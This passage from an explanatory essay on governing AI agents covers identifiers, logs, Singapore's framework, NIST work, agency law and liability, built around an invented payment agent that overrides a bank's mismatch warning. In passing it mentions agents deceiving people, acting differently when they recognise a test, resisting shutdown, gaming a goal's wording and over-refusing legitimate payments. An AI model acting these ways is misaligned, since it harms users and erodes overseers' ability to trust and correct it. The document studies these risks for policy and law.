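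| Certificate | An outside body's statement about the agent's tools, independence and data handling | The certifier, with a copy for the agent's provider | Whether the assistants could file claims without asking their users |
| Monitoring alert | The time and type of unusual behavior | The company that runs the agent | Whether anyone at the shop received a warning and when |
| Activity log | Messages, requests to tools, and results | Each company for its own agent, or a tool provider for requests it receives | Which message persuaded the refund agent to pay |

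Anyone investigating the case would need both an identifier to find out who was behind the claims and the shop's log to find out why the refund agent accepted them. Nugteren wants identifiers to be verifiable and logs to be detailed enough to reconstruct an interaction, with more detail where the risk is higher. She recommends piloting the technology before making it a legal standard.

Even complete logs may not be enough to identify the cause of a failure. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%. Human experts needed over 30 hours to label the failure logs and were often uncertain. Newer models may well do better, but the experts' difficulty suggests that some failures have no single obvious cause.

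### Privacy, control and evasion

An identifier that stays the same everywhere would reveal a great deal about its user. If a shop, a clinic and a dating site compared records, they could see that the same assistant had visited all three. Chan and colleagues discuss this privacy risk. An assistant could reduce it by showing each service a different label. The issuer would keep a record linking the labels and disclose it only under a court order. Because that record would be very sensitive, the issuer should not also be an advertising company.

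Identifiers also give power to whoever issues or checks them. Amazon wanted Perplexity's Comet to identify itself partly so that Amazon could block it. If every agent had a reliable identifier, large websites could admit their own agents and turn away those of competitors. A single official issuer could exclude small developers or people who build agents at home. Having several issuers use an open standard would reduce the risk of that exclusion, but it would not force Amazon to admit any agent. Lawmakers would have to decide separately when a website may refuse an identified agent.

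The objection about evasion is partly right. A criminal can run an agent at home without a label or copy someone else's label. In the *Agents of Chaos* experiment, researchers impersonated other people. But a label that software can check cryptographically is harder to fake than a name, and a shop can treat unlabeled agents with more caution, for example by asking for a photo of the broken lamp.

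Identifiers would help most with companies that make mistakes and are not trying to hide. If OpenAI's agent had carried a label with a contact address when it entered the Medicare portal, Services Australia could have known whom to call, but only once it noticed the visit.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's media and telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has developed a governance framework specifically for AI agents. The minister Josephine Teo launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry (MDDI) presents it as the first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. Version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 20 May.

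IMDA separates an agent's "action-space" (what its tools and permissions allow it to do) from its autonomy (how freely it decides what to do). This is clearer than a single scale of autonomy, because an agent can follow a strict procedure and still control a bank account, or plan freely with access only to public websites.

The framework has four parts:

- **Assessing and limiting risks in advance.** An organization should consider how serious an error would be and whether it could reverse the action. It should give each agent only the access it needs. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a responsible person, department or supervising agent, and appear in a central catalogue.
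- **Human accountability.** Someone should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions. The organization should also measure how often people reject requests and how fast they answer, because a reviewer who approves everything in two seconds may not be reading.
- **Technical controls.** IMDA prefers fixed limits to written instructions. Organizations should test whole tasks repeatedly, introduce agents gradually and keep monitoring them.
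- **Responsible users.** People should know what an agent may do and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Employees should keep the skills to do essential work without it.

IMDA's advice resembles the inventory method, but it also covers who inside a company makes each decision. One of its examples is Dayos, which uses an agent for internal IT requests. The agent automatically handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets. For another 30%, it proposes a solution and an engineer approves it. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

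The example also shows why reversibility is hard to judge. Dayos counts access requests among its low-risk, fully reversible cases. If the agent gives access to the wrong person, an engineer can withdraw it but cannot retrieve the files that person has already copied.

In a second example, which deals with spending, a human resources director at the Hong Kong company Terminal 3 sets a maximum for each month's salary transfer, and secure hardware blocks any payment above it. The agent sees only reference codes, not salaries or bank details. Terminal 3 sells data privacy technology, so its account is better evidence that such a design is possible than that it always works.

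IMDA revised the framework after feedback from more than 60 companies. Version 1.5 covers risks from several agents working together. For example, a support agent might grant refunds to close complaints quickly while another agent blocks those refunds to protect revenue. It also adds advice on reviewing changes, because a small change to one agent can affect others, and on agents bought from other companies.

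Singapore's framework is not binding, so a company that ignores it pays no fine, although other laws, such as those on personal data, still apply. Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* advises organizations to compare their deployments with the framework and update their policies. Voluntary guidance like this helps companies that want to behave well but does less for the customers of companies that ignore it.

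Singapore's government may go further. Tan reported on 7 October that the ministry considers existing guidelines applicable to agents but is reviewing its safeguards (*Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, 2026). A week later, IMDA announced an accreditation scheme for companies that test AI (AsiaOne, *No single safeguard is sufficient*, 2026). It also released a testing kit for agents, which checks the tools they use, the data they access and the decisions they make (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, 2026).

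Accreditation could matter more than another guideline, because a shop could ask for an accredited test before buying a refund agent. In November a member of parliament also raised the idea of a national digital identity infrastructure in a debate on agents, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). This would address a weakness of the framework's catalogues, which list a company's own agents but don't help it identify whose agent is writing to it.

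### American work on standards

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body that develops technical standards, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues. In January it had published a request for information covering prompt injection, manipulated data, controls on agents, and agents that satisfy the wording of a goal but not its purpose. Identity management for agents was one of six priority areas.

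NIST is also preparing "overlays" that adapt an existing catalogue of security controls to agents. A company could use one to check how its refund agent stores passwords or who can change its permissions.

The American work focuses on technical questions, whereas Singapore's framework also covers training, contracts and how a company divides responsibility internally. Both are voluntary. NIST's approach is better suited to agents that work across companies, because identifiers are useful only if many companies can read them. But even with a standard for identifying agents, a company or a lawmaker would still have to set limits on what they can do, such as requiring approval for refunds above €100.

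### How much developers disclose

All these proposals depend on information that developers often do not publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Staufer and colleagues, draws on public information and correspondence with developers to document 30 prominent agents. The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23.

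These figures measure disclosure, so they do not show that the agents were unsafe or untested. A company may keep its results private to avoid helping attackers, or because no customer has asked. The Index predates Singapore's testing kit and the start of the EU's transparency duties for agents in August 2026, so practice may have improved since.

Still, a shop would have trouble completing its refund inventory with most of these products. It could set spending limits and decide who approves what, but it could not look up how often the agent accepts a false claim about a broken lamp. It would have to test that itself or trust the vendor.

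## Proposals on who answers for what an agent does

Even a well-tested agent will sometimes cost someone money, and someone must then decide who pays. This is harder with an agent than with a chatbot, because several companies usually shape a single action and each can blame another. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996.

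### A payment to the wrong company

In this invented case, an accountancy firm uses an AI agent to pay its clients' bills. A bookkeeper tells it to "pay everything that's due and don't hold anything up". One client, a carpenter, owes a timber merchant €18,400. The agent looks up the merchant's account number with an online tool, which returns the account of an unrelated company with a similar name. The carpenter's bank compares the name with the account, as banks in the euro area must, and warns of a close but inexact match, but the agent confirms the payment anyway.

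The company that received the money is insolvent, and the merchant still wants to be paid. The bank followed the account number it received and passed on a warning, so it probably owes nothing. That leaves five parties:

| Party | What it controlled | Role under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Company that trained the model | How the model tends to react to a warning | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
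| Company that built the agent | Whether the program stops at an inexact match | Provider of the system |
| Supplier of the look-up tool | The account number | Usually none |
| Accountancy firm | The agent's permission to pay up to €20,000 without approval | Deployer |
| Bookkeeper | The instruction | None, because the bookkeeper acts for the firm |

The AI Act does little for the carpenter. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it gives individuals no right to sue, though they can rely on other laws. The paper considers the Act's lack of a role for tool suppliers perhaps the hardest part of the problem. The Act does require written agreements with suppliers, for which the AI Office may draft voluntary terms, but only for high-risk systems, and a payment agent is not one.

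The July 2026 amendments specify what the first provider must give a company that turns its product into a high-risk system: technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways of failing, and access for testing. But a provider that has clearly ruled out such a change still doesn't have to give any of this.

The roles can also merge. If the accountancy firm had downloaded an open model, written the program around it and connected it to the bank, Osmond and Jego would say the distinction between provider and deployer no longer held. The Act could probably cover this case by treating the firm as both, but the firm would still answer for a model whose training it knows little about.

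### What agency law reveals about the transfer

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on two ways of thinking about delegated work, one from economics and one from law. Economists study the costs that arise because someone who delegates a task, the principal, cannot fully observe or control whoever carries it out. The common law of agency sets out what the two owe each other. Kolt uses agency law to analyze AI agents but does not claim that courts should apply it to them directly.

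The first difficulty Kolt identifies is unequal information. The agent received the bank's warning, but the bookkeeper never saw it. A human agent must make reasonable efforts to pass on facts the principal would want. Kolt notes that researchers cannot yet reliably establish what an AI agent "knows". That wouldn't be necessary for this transfer, since a provider could have the program forward every bank warning to a person.

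The bookkeeper's instruction also left the agent a lot of discretion. "Don't hold anything up" might mean ignoring small discrepancies, or it might only mean paying before the weekend. Under agency law, a human agent is expected to interpret the principal's wishes reasonably and sometimes to ask about them. Kolt discusses training AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals, which would make them ask more often. This would have helped the bookkeeper, unless the agent asked so often that the bookkeeper stopped reading its questions.

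Loyalty is less straightforward. A dishonest employee might send the money to a friend, but Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. The companies that build them do have commercial interests, however. The developer might have chosen this look-up tool because its supplier pays a commission, even though a competitor's tool is more accurate. Lee, in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls developers "shadow principals" when they influence an agent in ways its user can't see, and she wants to adapt the duty of loyalty to cover them.

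A human agent may normally hand work to a subagent only if the principal seems to consent, or in an emergency when the principal can't be reached. If the look-up tool were itself an AI agent, the firm would struggle to show that the carpenter had agreed to the delegation.

### Why bonuses and penalties don't work on software

Employers use bonuses, supervision and the threat of dismissal to keep employees careful. Kolt doubts that these methods would work as well on AI agents. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observe that "robots don't necessarily care about money". A developer could program an agent to value its own wealth, but the agent would then have a reason to cheat its user. An agent that valued its own freedom might resist being switched off.

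Incentives also address the wrong problem in many cases. The payment agent had nothing to gain from the mistake. It handled an unfamiliar warning badly, which Kolt would call a failure of competence rather than motivation. Supervision is difficult because agents act quickly and often do work that their users can't easily judge. A second AI agent could check the first, but it might share the same faults.

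These objections apply to punishing the software. The companies behind it care about money and reputation, so a rule that makes one of them pay can still change how the next agent works. Some of the necessary control can come from engineering. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that the usual division of software between a client and a server restrains agents, arguably more strongly than the law restrains human agents. For example, a payment server that rejects every inexact match will stop the transfer whatever the model writes.

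### Kolt's three principles

Kolt proposes basing the governance of agents on inclusivity, visibility and liability. Inclusivity means that agents should serve interests beyond those of their users. In the transfer, the agent should have given some weight to the interests of the carpenter, whose money it was, as well as those of the hurried bookkeeper. Kolt does not say how an agent should weigh conflicting interests, so for now the principle is a goal that a court could not apply as a test.

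Agent identifiers, activity logs and better access for outside auditors would provide visibility into what agents do. With these, the carpenter's lawyer could at least find out which tool supplied the account number.

To decide who is liable, Kolt suggests asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to compensate for it. Preventing harm depends on access to information, such as safety test results, and on the power to change the agent. These questions are more useful than asking who is most to blame, because every company could respond to that by pointing to the agent's autonomy.

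His two criteria can conflict, however. The tool supplier might be two people with a database who could have prevented the error at almost no cost but could never repay €18,400. The model company could easily pay, but it did not know that its model was confirming bank transfers. If wealth counted for much, the model company would have to pay for the mistakes of everyone who used its model carelessly. It would be fairer to base liability on the ability to prevent the loss, and to use insurance when the liable party cannot pay.

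Kolt also sees a risk in copying agency law's standard of care, which expects more of specialists. A specialized payment agent would have to meet a higher standard than a general assistant doing the same job. Large developers might then avoid building specialized agents and leave them to smaller companies that make less reliable ones. Courts could prevent this by basing the standard on the task, so that any agent sending €18,400 has to check the account equally well.

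### Is an AI agent legally an agent?

Deborah DeMott of Duke University was the lead drafter of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American agency law. Under its comments, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent. Programs are "at present" "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". In an article from the same year, DeMott compared software agents to "a typewriter, a calculator, or a fax machine". On this view, the AI agent is only equipment, and agency law still governs the accountancy firm's relationships with the carpenter and the bookkeeper.

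Kolt thinks such comparisons are no longer accurate, since AI agents can deceive people and withhold information. Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar, argues that agency law has always allowed for agents who use their own judgment and even depart from instructions. The words "at present" also leave room for the rule to change.

But treating the AI as equipment has a practical advantage for the carpenter. A principal is generally not bound by what a human agent does beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. If the AI were legally an agent, the firm could argue that it had never authorized payments to doubtful accounts. Someone who misuses a fax machine can't make that argument. The philosopher Matthew Oliver warns that agency law could even reward carelessness, because a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has over the agent.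 A firm might then reduce its liability by supervising its software less.

The structure of agency law is another obstacle. *AI Agents are not ready*, a paper on American agency doctrine, stresses that the doctrine assumes one principal and one agent, while trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does. The paper also concludes that AI agents cannot meet a human agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience.

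Making the AI a legal person would not help the carpenter either, because he could win a case against it and find that it owned nothing. Shruti Rajagopalan rejects personhood in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have had legal personality, but only through human officeholders whom a court could question and replace, and an AI agent may have no such person behind it. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would also avoid personhood, by using agency law to attribute an AI system's acts to people. They think this achieves the practical aims of personhood without giving the system moral standing.

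### Judging conduct without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what someone meant to do. Fraud, for example, requires intent to deceive. If an AI agent has no intentions, a company might escape such rules by using software for work an employee used to do. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin address this in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024).

Ayres and Balkin propose judging AI agents by objective standards, as the law often judges people. A court can presume that someone intended the foreseeable results of an action, ask whether the action was reasonably careful, or impose liability regardless of care. Responsibility would then fall on the people and organizations that design, deploy and use the agent. Ayres and Balkin argue that these parties should not get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent".

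The court would ask whether a careful bookkeeper would have sent the €18,400 transfer after the bank's warning. A careful bookkeeper almost certainly would not have, and nobody would need to examine the model to decide this. The firm could not defend itself by showing that the agent had good intentions or no intentions.

An objective standard works well where people already do the same job, because the court can compare the agent with them. It works less well for an agent that reconciles 50,000 accounts in a minute, because no bookkeeper has ever done that. The standard also establishes only that the payment was careless, not how to divide the cost among the five parties.

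Other scholars have tried to fill in that last step. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, sorts cases into three kinds by how the user and the agent interacted. In the first, the user employed the agent as a tool, and the ordinary law of defective products and inadequate warnings applies. In the second, the user and the agent planned the action together. In the third, the agent drifted away on its own. The bookkeeper's single sentence could fit the first or the third, which suggests that courts would argue a great deal about the categories.

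Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven thinks tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, needs only targeted refinements, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He would treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. He compares the difficulty of proving what caused an AI failure to problems that courts already handle in medical malpractice cases.

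### Agents that refuse to break the law

Other proposals try to prevent the harm by designing agents to follow the law. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues call such systems "law-following AIs". According to The Regulatory Review's summary of their article, agents for high-stakes settings should refuse illegal actions even when breaking the law would serve their principals' goals. They would impose legal duties directly on the agents, without necessarily making them legal persons. They do not expect developers to translate every statute into code, because AI systems can already reason about laws written in ordinary language.

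In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), Kolt, Nick Caputo and colleagues treat this as one part of a wider research field. They want AI systems to comply with legal rules and to use methods of legal interpretation when reasoning about unclear instructions. They also see legal concepts, such as a fiduciary's duties, as a model for designing systems that people can trust.

A law-following agent might still have sent the carpenter's money to the wrong company, because a mistaken transfer is not a crime and the agent had no illegal goal to refuse. Following the law would have helped more if the bookkeeper had told the agent to move the money to a private account. It would also have helped the two agents in Anthropic's shop that were ready to sign an unlawful contract for onions. The wider approach of legal alignment comes closer to preventing the wrong transfer, because if the agent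 had interpreted "don't hold anything up" as a court would, it might have stopped to ask.

Critics can object that much of the law is vague. A duty to take "reasonable care", for example, does not specify when an inexact match is close enough. In an earlier article that Kolt quotes, Gervais and Nay accepted that a deeper understanding of law could handle most everyday situations but would "never handle the highly ambiguous" ones. An agent could ask a person about those, but if it also refused whenever the law was unclear, it would block many legitimate payments.

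Laws also conflict between countries. The United States penalizes certain payments connected with Cuba, while the EU's blocking statute forbids European companies from complying with some of the same American sanctions. A multinational company's agent could break American law by making a payment and EU law by refusing to make it. Lawyers facing such a conflict usually look for an exemption or ask an authority. An agent would need a rule about when to stop and hand the decision to a lawyer.

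Verifying that an agent follows the law may be the hardest problem. A developer can test whether an agent refuses obviously illegal requests, but that reveals little about how it will handle a long task in which each step looks lawful. Some models also behave differently when they appear to recognize a test. A certificate that an agent follows the law would therefore be weak evidence that it did so in a particular case, and anyone the agent harmed would still need someone to sue.

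### What lawmakers have enacted and proposed

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is the most important new statute. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, so an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. Software, including AI, now counts as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or on a company's servers.

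The directive deals with responsibility shared among several companies better than the AI Act does. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product, so liability could extend to the supplier of a defective tool that the manufacturer built into its agent. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that arise from updates or learning under its control. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, as long as the claimant shows that this is likely.

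None of this gets the carpenter's money back, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally, but not purely financial loss. A consumer whose agent deletes the family photos could therefore have a claim, while someone whose agent sends away their savings would not.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped. The Commission published it in 2022 for claims based on fault, which can cover financial losses where national law allows them. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's carelessness caused what an AI system did. For a system that was not high-risk, like the payment agent, they would have done so only if they found the causal link excessively difficult to prove. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.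 National rules on fault therefore still apply, and they differ considerably. In Germany, for instance, someone who loses only money through a stranger's simple negligence generally has no claim.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used AI cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the transfer had happened in California, the accountancy firm could not use that defense. It could still blame the look-up tool, because the law preserves other defenses, including arguments about causation and the fault of others. AB 316 leaves the court to decide which of the people involved are liable.

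Congress is considering a more direct rule. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The rule would suit a case like the Medicare breach, where the same company controlled the model and the test. It would suit the transfer less well, because the model's developer chose neither the tool nor the €20,000 limit. Much would depend on how the final text defines an action "against" someone.

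Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, also only a bill, would improve the evidence. The Regulatory Review reports that users' authorization would have to be documented, limited in scope and revocable, and that agents would have to keep records of their actions. The bill covers consumer-facing agents, so an accountancy firm's internal system would probably fall outside it.

### Strict liability, negligence and insurance

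In most countries, the carpenter's best claim today is against the accountancy firm, which had agreed to pay his bills with proper care. He has no contract with the other companies, and a negligence claim against them may fail because his loss is purely financial. The firm can then try to recover the money from its suppliers, if their terms allow it. Lawmakers who want a different result have several options:

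| Rule | Who pays the carpenter | What he has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Any party that was careless, if the law covers his kind of loss | Who was careless, and that this caused the loss |
| Strict liability for the firm | The firm | That its agent sent his money to the wrong account |
| Strict liability for the agent's provider | The provider | That the agent caused the loss, and perhaps that it was defective |
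| Insurance covering his loss | The insurer | That the policy covers it |

In a 1947 American judgment, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a bookkeeper needs two minutes, worth about €1, to check an inexact match, and one such match in 200 leads to the wrong account. For an €18,400 payment, the expected loss is 18,400 ÷ 200, or €92, so skipping the check would be negligent by Hand's test.

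The carpenter's only evidence is a bank statement, while the other parties each hold part of the logs and settings, as in the case of the hospital's purchasing agent. Proving who was careless could easily cost more than €18,400.

Strict liability avoids part of this, because it does not depend on how carefully anyone acted. It would also encourage the liable company to find precautions that a court would not think of. But it prevents losses only if that company can do something about them. The firm using the agent can lower the payment limit or choose another agent. The agent's provider can make every copy of the program stop at an inexact match, which would protect all its customers at once. The model company is less directly involved and would have to guess how others use its product.

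Not every agent needs the same rule. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2026), Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, compares agents to animals and places them on a scale from Pomeranian to wolf, according to how domesticated or dangerous they are. The common law has traditionally made the keeper of a wild animal pay for any harm it does, while the owner of an ordinary dog often pays only if the owner was careless or the dog had shown signs of being dangerous. An agent that drafts invoices could come under the milder rule, and one that can empty a client's account under the stricter one. The law would have to consider an agent's permissions as well as its record, because a harmless assistant can become dangerous once someone connects it to a bank.

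For payment agents, a reasonable rule would make the firm compensate its client whether or not the firm was at fault. The firm could then recover the money from the agent's provider if the agent accepted doubtful accounts by default. If the provider had kept no usable log, a court should presume that the agent was to blame. The provider could in turn claim against the tool supplier, whose records it can understand better than the client can. Each claim would then be made by the party most able to prove it, though small firms would need enough money to pay their clients before recovering it from the provider.

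Insurance can provide that money. An insurer could pay the carpenter within weeks and argue with the five parties afterwards. It could also charge firms less if they require a person to check inexact matches, which would encourage prevention without a new statute. However, insurance works best when losses are independent. If 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a wrong transfer in a year, an insurer can expect about 100 claims and will rarely see more than 130. But if all of them use the same model and a faulty update makes it ignore bank warnings, thousands of claims could arrive on the same morning.
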